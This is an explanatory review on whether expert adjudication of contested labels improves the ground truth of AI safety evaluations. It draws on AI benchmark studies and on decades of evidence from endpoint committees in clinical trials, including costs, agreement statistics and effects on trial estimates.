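# Does expert adjudication of contested labels improve the ground truth of AI safety evaluations?

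## What contested labels are and how experts settle them

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves unsafely, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or by overlooking a sign that a user is suicidal. Testers usually publish the result as a failure rate, the share of conversations in which the model behaved unsafely. To calculate it, a person, or a language model acting as an automated judge, reads each conversation and gives it a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A label is contested when two labellers disagree, or when a labeller disagrees with an automated judge. Many teams settle contested labels through adjudication, in which a senior expert reviews the conversation and makes a decision that replaces the conflicting labels. The label that testers then treat as correct, whether it comes from agreement or adjudication, is called the reference label or ground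 truth.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot late at night that his girlfriend has moved out, that he has tried everything, and that he can't take it anymore. The chatbot answers kindly and suggests that he call a friend and perhaps see a therapist, but it doesn't give a crisis number, which the testers' rule requires whenever a user may be thinking of suicide. One labeller thinks he means the breakup and marks the reply safe, while another thinks he means his life and marks it unsafe. Both read the conversation carefully, and the man wrote nothing else that would show which he meant.

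Suppose the test has 200 conversations and the labellers agree that 10 replies are unsafe. The ruling on this conversation decides whether the failure rate is 5.0 or 5.5 percent, a small difference. With eight such cases, the published rate could be anywhere from 5 to 9 percent. A single ruling changes the rate more when testers count failures only among crisis conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real mental-health conversations, reports as its main figure the share of clinician-confirmed sessions about suicidal thoughts or self-injury in which the user got no crisis resources. If the invented test had 20 agreed crisis conversations and 2 failures among them, the rate would be 10 percent. A ruling that the man was in crisis would make it 3 out of 21, or 14 percent.

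Real labels can change a result by more than that. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology on safety rules for mental-health chatbots. Their rules cover the man's exact phrase, which can signal a crisis when it refers to the person's life but not when it refers to a breakup. The two clinicians labelled 94 messages and differed on some aspect of 52, most often on which safety rules were relevant or how severe the message was. Both had agreed beforehand that the more experienced clinician's label would be the reference, and the team kept the other as an alternate. They then measured how often an automated judge failed to object when a reply lacked a required crisis resource. It missed 2 of 13 cases (15.4 percent) against the reference labels and 1 of 18 (5.6 percent) against the alternates,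 although its verdicts were the same both times. Lyu and colleagues do not interpret counts this small, and none of their conclusions changed direction under the alternates, but anyone choosing a judge by its miss rate would have seen quite different rates depending on which labels were used.

### The route of a label

Experts usually start with a written rubric that defines each label and often gives examples. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents damage correct work after someone falsely blames them for a fault. Under the protocol, the team freezes the definitions before drawing a sample. Two experts, the first-line labellers, then independently label each of 60 recorded runs and quote the message or action that supports each label. They don't know which model produced the run or what the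 automated judge decided. A third expert sees both sets of reasons and the original material and settles any disagreements, and the team keeps the original labels alongside the ruling.

In 90 percent of the 60 runs, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had accepted the blame. A third expert settled the other six or so. The automated judge matched the final labels in 85 percent of runs. The third expert's rulings could shift that score by as much as ten percentage points, so how accurate the judge appears depends noticeably on one person's decisions.

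Other teams vary the steps. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, requires annotators to pass a qualification test and a practice round first. The ruling may come from a senior reviewer, a panel or a discussion, but some contested items never get a ruling. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents notice risks in their tasks, collected three human labels per item and dropped 8 of 251 items from its validation sample, four because the scenario was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. Humans may also review labels only after models have assigned them. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, three language models label each item. When they split two to one, a fourth model reviews the case, and experts inspect 40 percent of those splits.

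Testers use the finished reference label to score models, as in the failure rates above, and to check automated judges. In such checks, a few human labels support many machine ones. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 replies in 12 South Asian languages. Bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them, with a second annotator for some, and a senior reviewer adjudicated the final labels. The case for trusting GPT-4o's other 57,000 labels rests on how well it matched the human labels on that sample.

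The remaining use of labels is to train safety classifiers, or guardrails, which are models that screen requests, replies or plans for danger. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which trains a safety model on text and images, sends disputed cases to a lead adjudicator and then to a vote. *PlanGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail for robots and other embodied agents, labelled its training data by majority vote of three automated judges and had three experts relabel a random 1 percent as a check. The experts' consensus matched the majority in 96 percent of cases. If a reviewer's habit of judgment gets into the training labels, the classifier may continue to apply it to new users after testing ends.

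### The same procedure in medicine

Clinical trials have settled contested labels in much the same way for decades. A trial of a heart drug counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and the doctor at the hospital where the patient arrives typically labels each event first. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes how specialists then review that label. An office collects the hospital notes, heart tracings, laboratory reports and scans, and sends them to two independent reviewers from an endpoint committee, a group of specialists who decide whether the reported event meets the trial's definition. The reviewers' decision stands if they agree. Otherwise, they may resolve the disagreement between themselves, or several senior specialists may meet to reach a consensus.

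Cancer trials use a similar process called central review. Two independent radiologists read a patient's scans to see whether the tumour has grown, and a third decides if they disagree.

Reviewers in both settings are blinded. The trial hides which treatment the patient received, and Mao and colleagues hid the model's identity from their experts. A site doctor often knows the treatment and may judge a doubtful chest pain more leniently when the patient is on a promising new drug. This kind of error is called differential error because it is more frequent in one group or tends in a different direction there, and it can distort the comparison between the groups.

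Trials are useful for measuring the effect of adjudication because many keep both the site doctors' reports and the committee's rulings. Researchers can calculate the result from each set of labels and compare the two to see what the review changed. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a systematic review published in 2016, gathered 47 trials with 275,078 patients that reported the same outcome both ways. Lyu and colleagues also calculated their result both ways, using 94 messages. This comparison alone cannot show which set of labels is correct, so it cannot establish whether the review improved the result.

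### Measures of agreement and effect

An effect estimate is the measured difference between two treatments or two models. If model A fails in 10 of 100 conversations and model B in 20 of 100, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio of A's failure rate to B's is 0.5.

Trials that follow patients over time often report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events under one treatment divided by the rate under the other. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for heart attacks means that patients on the new drug have them at 80% of the rate of patients on the old one. Other trials report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of cases where the event happened divided by the number where it did not. If model A's odds of failure are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and model B's are 20 to 80, or 0.25, the odds ratio is 0.44.

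The Cochrane reviewers compare two sets of labels from the same trial by calculating a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio from the site labels divided by the odds ratio from the committee labels. If the site labels give an odds ratio of 0.72 and the committee labels give 0.80, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.90. A value below 1 means that the new treatment looked better under the site labels than under the committee labels. A value of exactly 1 means that the committee's review did not change the effect estimate, even if it changed many individual labels.

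Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a labeller or an automated judge matches the reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of true cases labelled as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases labelled as non-cases. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the crisis rule was relevant to 18 of the 94 messages according to the reference labels. Their revised automated crisis signal flagged 15 of those 18, a sensitivity of 83.3 percent, and correctly did not flag 46 of the other 76, a specificity of 60.5 percent. Both figures depend on which labels serve as the reference, since there are 26 crisis messages instead of 18 under the alternate labels.

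Kappa measures agreement between labellers after allowing for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two clinicians agreed on the relevance of the crisis rule for 80 of 94 messages, or 85 percent. Because most messages were not crises, two people who marked 18 and 26 of them at random would still agree about 64 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.59. Related statistics such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two labellers and have roughly the same scale. All of them measure consistency, so two labellers with the same wrong idea would get a kappa of 1.

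### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

When a committee decides whether a patient had a heart attack, it can be right or wrong about a physical event, the death of heart muscle, which blood tests can detect. The label "unsafe" depends partly on what happened in the conversation and partly on a policy that somebody chose. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, see the relevant safety rule beside each item and say whether the item breaks it, so the same item could get a different label under a different rule.

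In a pilot by Lyu and colleagues, one message raised the question of whether self-injury without suicidal intent should call for a crisis resource. One clinician decided in writing that it should. When the team applied the revised rule to facts it had already extracted, 5 of 294 conversations went from "pass" to "block", although their text had not changed. An expert who settles a case like this is setting policy as well as reading a conversation, whereas an endpoint committee is supposed to do only the reading.

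This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Held notes that an expert group has updated the definition of a heart attack several times, and that a single trial often reports bleeding under several definitions. Some AI failures, meanwhile, are matters of fact. Mao and colleagues, for example, test whether an agent has damaged accounting software by running 17 currency splits through it and counting how many fail to add up to the last cent.

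Most safety labels fall somewhere between simple factual checks and contested policy questions, and agreement tends to drop as labels require more judgement. In *BabelSafe*, individual annotators matched the dataset's labels for 88.1 percent of the basic queries but 72.6 percent of the model responses. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for checking whether a tutoring question was scientifically sound and realistic, and 0.74 for deciding whether it posed the intended risk to learning. Different people did these two tasks, so the difference between the tasks may not explain the whole drop.

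Medicine can also check diagnoses against patient outcomes, a check that AI labels mostly lack. Researchers can see whether a patient with a suspected heart attack recovered or died and compare how well each diagnosis predicted that, but labellers usually don't learn what a user did after a chat ended. Evidence from clinical trials should apply best to AI labels when the rubric is settled and labellers disagree about what a conversation contains, rather than about what the rule should be.

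### Three positions on adjudication

Some researchers hold that expert review makes labels more accurate. In line with this view, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a suicide-risk benchmark, treats expert clinicians as the standard that the benchmark's ratings must match. Others hold that expert review changes too little to justify its cost, an argument that Held reports from the debate over endpoint committees. A third view is that a final ruling hides real disagreement between competent people. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescent mental-health conversations, lends this view some support, because its clinicians still disagreed after calibration sessions that had helped to align their ratings.

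## The case that expert review makes labels more accurate

The people who run endpoint committees make the fullest case for expert review. Scott Solomon, a cardiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, summarized it in a debate included in *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), the Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of a workshop held there. He argued that trials measure a drug's effect by counting events, and doctors have imperfect knowledge of those events. If they count inconsistently, the noise can hide a real effect. A committee applies the same definition to every case, which is hard to do when each doctor decides alone.

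Two longer statements came out of meetings that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-sponsored. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) covers drug trials, and *Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity of endpoint assessment* (Seltzer, Heise and colleagues, 2017) covers medical devices. Jonathan Seltzer, the lead author of both, worked for ACI Clinical, a company that specialises in endpoint committees, and Held's centre in Uppsala also offers the service. These ties are a reason to check their evidence, some of which is thin.

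Regulators are more reserved. Under FDA's 2024 draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, companies "may choose" to set up an endpoint committee. If they do, FDA expects the reviewers to be blinded, even when doctors and patients know the treatment. ICH, the international council that writes common standards for drug trials, gives nearly the same advice and asks for relevant expertise, written procedures and managed conflicts of interest. In 2015, Seltzer and colleagues could cite regulatory guidance recommending a committee for heart events only for new type 2 diabetes drugs.

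According to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*, a report on a stroke trial, more than 80 percent of cardiovascular trials report using adjudication. The FDA and its European counterpart consider it particularly valuable when the treatment isn't blinded, or when the outcome is complex or partly subjective. The same report cites earlier studies in which local assessors who knew which treatment patients had received often exaggerated its effect.

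### Expectation and local habit

Surgeons who test a new heart device are often enthusiastic about it. Seltzer and colleagues argued in 2017 that this enthusiasm can bias a doctor's judgment of whether the device caused a complication, and that doctors may also misjudge events that reflect badly on their own care. The treatment can't be hidden from the surgeon when the alternative is open surgery, which is why Bram Zuckerman of the FDA told the DCRI workshop that objective adjudication is essential in cardiac device trials. Blinded reviewers avoid the problem, although masking the treatment can make a record harder to follow.

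The same bias exists in safety labelling. A labeller who knows that a reply came from a model with a good reputation may judge it more leniently, and a tester who spent a morning on a trick prompt may want it to have worked. But an evaluation team can usually remove the model's name before the first labeller sees the conversation, whereas a surgeon always knows what he implanted. For AI labels, this is mainly an argument for blinding everybody. It supports adding a separate senior reviewer only where the first labeller can't be blinded, for instance because the tester who wrote the prompt also labels the reply.

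Differences in local practice are harder to remove. In 2015 Seltzer and colleagues noted that two doctors with similar training at the same hospital can legitimately disagree about whether an event counts, and the problem grows in a large trial. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results of a Randomised Controlled Trial* describes how ADVANCE, a diabetes trial, handled these disagreements. Doctors at the trial sites, who had trained in many countries, made the first diagnosis. A committee that included heart, kidney and eye specialists then read the scans, notes and death certificates, translated where necessary, and confirmed or replaced each diagnosis using one set of definitions.

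The argument is strongest where first-line labellers work outside their own field. An arthritis drug may affect the heart, for example, so rheumatologists end up reporting heart attacks. Experienced committee members told the meeting behind the 2015 report that they had reclassified many such events. The only figure comes from ACI Clinical's own files on a large trial run by doctors who weren't cardiologists. For almost half of the deaths, the site and the committee disagreed about whether the cause was cardiovascular. Seltzer and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They also advise against reviewing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in blinded trials run by heart doctors, because they found no convincing evidence that review adds much there. Even these advocates therefore tie the value of review to the reviewer knowing more than the first labeller.

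A general labeller who sees questions about malware, medication and a custody dispute in turn is in the rheumatologist's position. By contrast, the two clinicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues differed in experience but worked in the same field, so the case for letting one overrule the other is weaker.

### False events, missed events and the expectation of a check

If doctors in a drug trial record indigestion as a heart attack, a drug that prevents heart attacks will look less effective than it is, because these false events occur in both groups. False alarms similarly shrink the relative difference between two models. The models in the earlier example failed in 10 and 20 of 100 conversations. Adding ten false alarms to each would move the ratio of their failure rates from 0.5 to 0.67.

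Seltzer and colleagues cite BEST, a trial of a beta blocker for heart failure, as an example of what a committee can remove. Committee review reduced the count of heart failure events in the treatment group by 21 percent. Fewer events normally make an estimate less precise, but the estimated treatment effect stayed about the same size and lost no precision, as one would expect if the committee had mostly removed noise. But the trial would have given much the same answer without the committee, which is also what Cochrane found on average across 47 trials.

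Site doctors miss events too. Seltzer and colleagues recommended in 2015 that staff search the trial's records for certain complaints, medicines and laboratory results, and send the committee cases that the site never reported as heart events. The committee can rule only on the cases it receives, so it is the search that finds the missed events. An AI team that adjudicates only contested labels won't get this benefit, because when two labellers overlook the same line in a conversation, they agree and nobody checks the conversation again.

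The last argument is that people label more carefully when they expect a check. The 2015 report suggests that a committee could sample each hospital's cases and watch the weaker hospitals more closely, and participants in the DCRI workshop wanted targets for how often sites and committees disagree. Doctors who know their cases may be checked might keep better records, but a tired labeller might also relax because somebody senior will read the case anyway. Seltzer and colleagues list adjudication for quality control as a topic for future study. If the effect exists, it should depend on checking a random sample of all labels, because labellers who are reviewed only when they disagree have a reason to guess what the other labeller will say.

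### Retina specialists and diabetic eye disease

A study of eye photographs labelled for AI offers more detailed evidence. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors grade the damage from a photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The earliest signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that are easy to overlook. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of settling disagreements about these grades.

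Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. Krause and colleagues compared these consensus grades with those that a majority vote of the same specialists would have produced.

The majority vote and the specialists' consensus differed on 113 photographs, about 6 percent, and the consensus was more severe in 97 of those. The consensus graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. The majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9 percent), including 22 it had graded as showing no disease at all. The specialists also moved 10 photographs from moderate or worse to below moderate. The share graded moderate or worse therefore rose only from 10.8 to 11.6 percent, a net change of 15 photographs, even though 35 had crossed that threshold.

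Single graders did much worse than either method. Measured against the consensus, individual specialists found 74 to 82 percent of the moderate-or-worse cases. Three general ophthalmologists, grading the same photographs separately, each found 75 to 76 percent. A majority vote raised the figure to 88 percent for the specialists and 84 percent for the ophthalmologists. Two of the three specialists did no better than the ophthalmologists, even though the comparison favored the specialists, whose own grades had gone into the consensus. Most of the improvement came from combining several readings and discussing the differences, so a team that gives its contested labels to one senior person may miss most of it.

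One retina specialist then examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, and gave each a likely cause.

| Likely cause of the difference | Photographs | Consensus more severe | Consensus less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
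| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The ophthalmologists missed small lesions and mistook dust spots and lens marks for disease. These were the two largest causes of the differences, and they pushed grades in opposite directions. Differences over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide between a mild and a moderate grade, were about equally common in both directions. That pattern looks more like the result of a difficult distinction than of a consistent tendency in one group.

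Some disagreements were about the grading rule. To decide whether a patient might have swelling at the centre of the retina, the graders looked for fatty deposits within a set distance of the centre. Some specialists had been using twice the distance in the protocol. The discussion revealed this, and the team reassessed every photograph it might have affected. The specialists also agreed on finer definitions of the borders between grades, and said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in everyday practice. So part of what they added was a more precise rule, which the ophthalmologists had never had the chance to apply.

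Krause and colleagues also used adjudication to choose a model's settings. The more than 1.6 million training photographs were too many to discuss one by one, so they adjudicated 3,737 others for this purpose. The model agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual doctor did. They credit the small adjudicated set with a substantial improvement over the previous model, but the new one also had more training photographs, sharper images and a newer design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adjudicated grades contributed.

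### Errors a senior reviewer could correct in safety labels

Labellers can miss a detail in a long conversation, much as graders can miss a microaneurysm. Suppose a man tells a chatbot in his third message that his former wife has a court order against him. Sixty messages later he asks when the primary school in her suburb lets out, and the chatbot tells him. A labeller who skimmed the third message sees a harmless question about school hours. If a reviewer pointed out the court order, the labeller would probably agree at once, so correcting this error takes time and attention more than seniority.

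A hurried labeller may wrongly mark a reply as unsafe when it teaches post-room staff to recognise a suspicious parcel, because it shares much of its vocabulary with a reply that helps somebody send one. The same mistake is likely to recur throughout a dataset. Once a reviewer has identified it, the team can correct the whole batch and add an example to the rubric.

A labeller might misread the policy. Suppose it forbids a chatbot to calculate a personal dose of a prescription drug but lets it repeat the dose printed in the package leaflet. A labeller who remembers this as "no doses" will mark every answer that quotes a leaflet's dose as unsafe, much as some of the retina specialists used the wrong distance when measuring from the centre. A reviewer who knows the policy well can correct this error with some confidence, provided the written rule settles the case.

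Expertise matters most for judging technical harm. A user asks for a program that sends customer records to a bank, and the chatbot writes one that works, but one line switches off the check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. Two lay labellers can read that line carefully and still call the program safe, while a security engineer would probably spot the problem quickly. Experts can also correct the opposite error, when lay labellers mark a page of alarming chemistry as harmful but it is nonsense that nobody could use. Sending only contested labels to the expert is a poor way to catch either error, because labellers who lack the same knowledge will often agree. The expert has to label technical items from the start, or at least see a sample of those on which the lay labellers agreed.

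Results from medicine can't be used to predict how often experts would overturn lay labels on safety items. The retina specialists' consensus differed from the ophthalmologists' majority on about 11 percent of photographs, and ACI Clinical's committee differed from site doctors on almost half of the deaths. Both comparisons were between groups of trained doctors, and the gap evidently depends on the task. A comparison on safety items would have to report results separately for chemistry, code, suicide risk and so on, because an overall average would be little help to a team deciding where to use its experts' time.

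### Closer to the truth or only different

A high rate of overturned labels doesn't show that the new ones are better. In the heart trial PURSUIT, which Held cites, the committee and the site doctors reported significantly different rates of heart attack, and either could have been right. The eye study has the same weakness. Krause and colleagues used the specialists' consensus as the standard, so every change the specialists made counted as a correction, even if they had talked one another into a wrong grade.

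One result in the study is more persuasive because it comes from a model rather than from the specialists who held the discussion. A microaneurysm filled a pixel or less at the low resolution of an earlier model, and about seven pixels at the new resolution. Krause and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives a photograph with any disease a higher score than a healthy one. Sharper images raised that probability from 0.952 to 0.984 when the model was judged against the consensus grades, but by only about one percentage point at most when it was judged against the same specialists' majority vote. We would expect this difference if the discussion had found real lesions that the vote had missed. It isn't proof, because the team had chosen the model's settings using photographs graded by the same discussion procedure, which may have biased the model towards the consensus.

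In heart trials, the same change of labels has been used to argue both for and against adjudication. In CHARM-Preserved, the drug candesartan appeared to help patients with one form of heart failure when the team used the site doctors' labels, but not when it used the committee's. Chris O'Connor, who argued against Solomon at the DCRI workshop, counted this against adjudication, because the site doctors' labels would probably have led to approval of the drug. Seltzer and colleagues count it as a success, because I-PRESERVE, a later trial of the same class of drug, found no benefit either. The later trial does favour the committee, but it tested whether that type of drug works, so it can't settle which of the original hospital admissions the committee labelled correctly. O'Connor also objected that a committee never sees what the doctor saw at the bedside, and reading the file more carefully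 won't make up for that.

Showing that expert review makes labels more accurate requires a check that doesn't come from the reviewers. For some AI labels, a team can run the program to see whether it accepts a false bank, or plant conversations whose correct labels it already knows and count how often the reviewers choose the correct label. Krause and colleagues rightly suggest comparing different adjudication groups, but even a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's rulings is a weaker test, because two panels with the same training may make the same mistake. These checks can't confirm the label for the man whose girlfriend had moved out, because only he knew what he meant.

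## The case that expert review costs more than it changes

Sceptics of adjudication ask whether the committee's rulings changed the trial's finding about the treatment. They can do this without settling whether the site doctor or the committee was right about a particular patient. Their main evidence is the ratio described earlier, the effect estimate from the site doctors' labels divided by the one from the committee's. A ratio of 1 means the rulings didn't change the estimate. Researchers average these ratios over many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

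### Pooled results from heart, stroke and other trials

The 47 trials in Cochrane's review had an average ratio of 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.97 to 1.04. If the committees' labels gave a drug an odds ratio of 0.80, the site doctors' labels would on average have given one between 0.78 and 0.83. The review covered only outcomes that require some judgement, where a committee ought to make the most difference.

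*Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes* (Pogue, Walter and Yusuf, 2009) found the same average ratio, 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02), in ten heart trials with 95,038 participants and more than 9,000 events. A single centre managed all ten, using similar procedures. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of adjudication. One of these covered 15 trials, and the 14 that counted strokes, alone or with other events, had an average ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). No stroke trial in the review would have reached a different conclusion without its adjudication committee.

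There is a little evidence from other fields too. In a follow-up of people whose mothers had received steroids before birth, *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone* found that questionnaires combined with health records gave effects similar to those from an expert panel's labels. The Cochrane and Pogue results may not be independent, though, because Cochrane's reviewers also collected trials from earlier meta-analyses, and some of Pogue's ten may be among the 47.

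### Hundreds of changed labels and nearly the same estimate

In ADVANCE, a diabetes trial with 215 sites in 20 countries, a committee re-read the site doctors' diagnoses. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that the doctors recorded at least one main event, such as a heart attack, a stroke or new kidney damage, in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed an event in 2,077 of these patients and rejected the other 366, then added 48 patients after searching the trial's database for missed events. It rejected more than a quarter of the non-fatal strokes and almost a quarter of the non-fatal heart attacks.

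The POINT trial compared clopidogrel plus aspirin with aspirin alone in 4,881 people who had just had a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a "mini-stroke" whose symptoms soon pass. Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*, found that the trial's site doctors and reviewers agreed on 91 percent of the main events.

ASCEND, which tested aspirin and omega-3 capsules in 15,480 people with diabetes, relied on less qualified first-line labellers. Most reports came from the patients themselves, through six-monthly postal questionnaires. *Comparison of the Accuracy and Completeness of Records of Serious Vascular Events* (Harper, Mafham and colleagues, 2021) shows that doctors confirmed only 363 of 494 reported heart attacks and 371 of 488 reported strokes. The doctors also found 86 heart attacks among 968 reports of a hospital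 stay for angina.

| Trial and treatment | Patients with an event, before and after review | Reduction in risk, original labels | Reduction in risk, reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure drugs | 2,443 and 2,125 | 8% (−1 to 15) | 9% (0 to 17) |
| ADVANCE, strict glucose control | 2,443 and 2,125 | 8% (1 to 15) | 10% (2 to 18) |
| POINT, clopidogrel | 299 and 281 | 24% (5 to 40) | 25% (5 to 41) |
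| ASCEND, aspirin | 1,588 and 1,401 | 10% (1 to 19) | 12% (3 to 21) |
| ASCEND, omega-3 | 1,588 and 1,401 | −1% (−12 to 8) | 3% (−8 to 13) |

All five estimates moved slightly in the treatment's favour, as we would expect from Solomon's argument about noise. But in SOCRATES, a similar trial of the drug ticagrelor, the reduction went from 12 to 11 percent, and Cochrane's average shows no general tendency either way. The committee in ADVANCE also left fewer events to count, which made most of the confidence intervals slightly wider. A regulator who insists that the interval exclude zero might still care about the first row, where the lower limit moved from −1 to 0.

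The estimates held steady because the reviewers removed similar proportions of events from both groups. In POINT, the count fell from 129 to 121 patients in the clopidogrel group and from 170 to 160 in the placebo group, about 6 percent in each. One possible reason is that some false events are milder forms of the same illness, which the drug may also prevent. In ASCEND, for example, doctors relabelled 38 of the 488 reported strokes as transient ischaemic attacks.

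AI labels may not follow this pattern. A labeller who reacts to the vocabulary of harmless replies will raise false alarms wherever the prompts are frightening, so two models that answer the same prompts may get about the same number. Equal numbers of false alarms pull the ratio of failure rates towards 1, as in the earlier example of ten for each model. The ratio doesn't change if false alarms make up the same proportion of each model's "unsafe" labels. A team could find out which pattern its labels follow by reviewing a random sample of the "unsafe" labels for each model.

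### The price of a changed label

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*, asked trial teams how long their reviewers had spent on each case and what they earned. To this they added a standard fee of £10 per review, £40 of office work per case and £650 for a website. In the seven trials where review changed any labels, the average cost was £2,295 per changed label. The other two trials paid for the review of 58 cases and changed nothing, though neither spent more than £4,000. Three of the nine spent over £100,000 each. (The 2022 review says two, but the cost study's own figures show three.)

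That average gives a trial with 2 changed labels the same weight as one with 98. The combined cost of all nine trials, divided by the 303 labels they changed, is about £1,600 per label. Both figures are rough, because the teams were recalling their work, in some cases decades later, and the office costs were an assumption.

The cost of each changed label depends heavily on how often the first label was wrong. In PROGRESS and TARDIS, two trials of drugs to prevent further strokes, reviewing a case cost fairly similar amounts, about £63 and £82. But review changed 10 percent of the labels in PROGRESS and only 2 percent in TARDIS, so each changed label cost £635 in PROGRESS and £3,989 in TARDIS. An AI team that reviews only contested labels should therefore pay less per change than one that reviews everything, since contested labels are more likely to be wrong.

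Hata and colleagues guessed that expert review in ADVANCE cost more than a million dollars, mostly for collecting extra documents, translating them, paying the reviewers and running a database. By that figure, it cost at least $2,400 for each of the 414 patients whose status changed. Review also takes time. In the stroke trial ENOS, reviewers settled 88 percent of events within a day, but another 9 percent took at least 90 days, usually because the reviewers were waiting for more information from the hospital.

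A defender of committees could reply that, like house insurance, they can be worth having even if most trials never need them. Hata and colleagues partly agree, since they think the committee's reassurance to regulators and health funders was important. Whether a committee is worth its cost depends on how often a trial would go wrong without one, and the same studies give some idea of where that risk is highest.

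### Unblinded doctors, subjective judgements and rare events

Cochrane's reviewers divided their trials by whether the site doctors knew the treatment and by how cases reached the committee. In the 35 trials with blinded doctors, the ratio was 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04). In ten trials where unblinded doctors chose the cases the committee saw, it was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), so the doctors' labels made the treatment look slightly worse, if anything. In the remaining two trials, the doctors were also unblinded, but the committee's cases were found independently of them. The ratio there was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12).

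Differences this large between the groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred (P = 0.03). Godolphin and colleagues quote a weaker figure from the same review, P = 0.07, for blinding. The only group that shows the bias expected from doctors who favour a new treatment contains just two trials. Still, the contrast makes sense. If enthusiastic doctors fail to report some heart attacks in the new treatment's group, a committee that sees only their reports can't count them. Both sets of labels then contain the same bias, so the ratio can be close to 1 even though both estimates are wrong.

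The doctors in ADVANCE knew who was receiving strict glucose control, and their labels made the treatment look slightly less effective than the committee's did. Pogue and colleagues found no difference between blinded and unblinded trials, although few of their trials were unblinded. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found a slight difference between local and central readings of disease progression in cancer trials with unblinded doctors. Godolphin and colleagues conclude that a stroke trial may not need a committee if its doctors are blinded, but may well need one if they are not. They base their advice on unblinded trials partly on simulations, in which a small amount of error could change a result if it favoured one treatment.

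Subjective judgements also produce more disagreement. In ENOS, a trial of a blood pressure patch in stroke patients, doctors judged whether the treatment had caused each serious adverse event, such as pneumonia or a second stroke, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". A blinded expert then judged the same events. According to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results*, the doctors and the expert agreed on 808 of 1,452 events, or 56 percent (the 2022 review gives 54), with a kappa of 0.31. They agreed on the diagnosis itself, such as whether the patient had pneumonia, 88 percent of the time.

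Most of the disagreements about cause made little practical difference, since three quarters of them were between "definitely not" and "unlikely". When the researchers combined "probably" and "definitely" into one category and everything else into another, agreement rose to 99 percent. But that figure is high mainly because the site doctors and the expert rarely blamed the treatment. The site doctors rated 27 events as "probably" or "definitely" caused by it, and the expert agreed on only 12 of them. Safety evaluations of AI models also often contain a few failures among many harmless replies, so raters can agree on 99 percent of the labels and still disagree about most of the cases that matter.

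Expert review in ENOS also moved events between categories. Under the site doctors' labels, 57 patients with the patch and 32 without it had a recurrent stroke, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.007). Under the expert's labels, the counts were 47 and 35, and the difference was no longer significant. For worsening of the original stroke, the expert's labels widened the difference from 50 against 37 to 59 against 37, which made it significant. The total number of patients with any serious event barely changed. The researchers advise caution because the numbers were small and they had run many tests. But anyone looking up a particular side effect would have found a different warning depending on whose labels the trial used. An AI team that publishes failure rates for separate kinds of harm could have the same problem even if its overall rate is stable.

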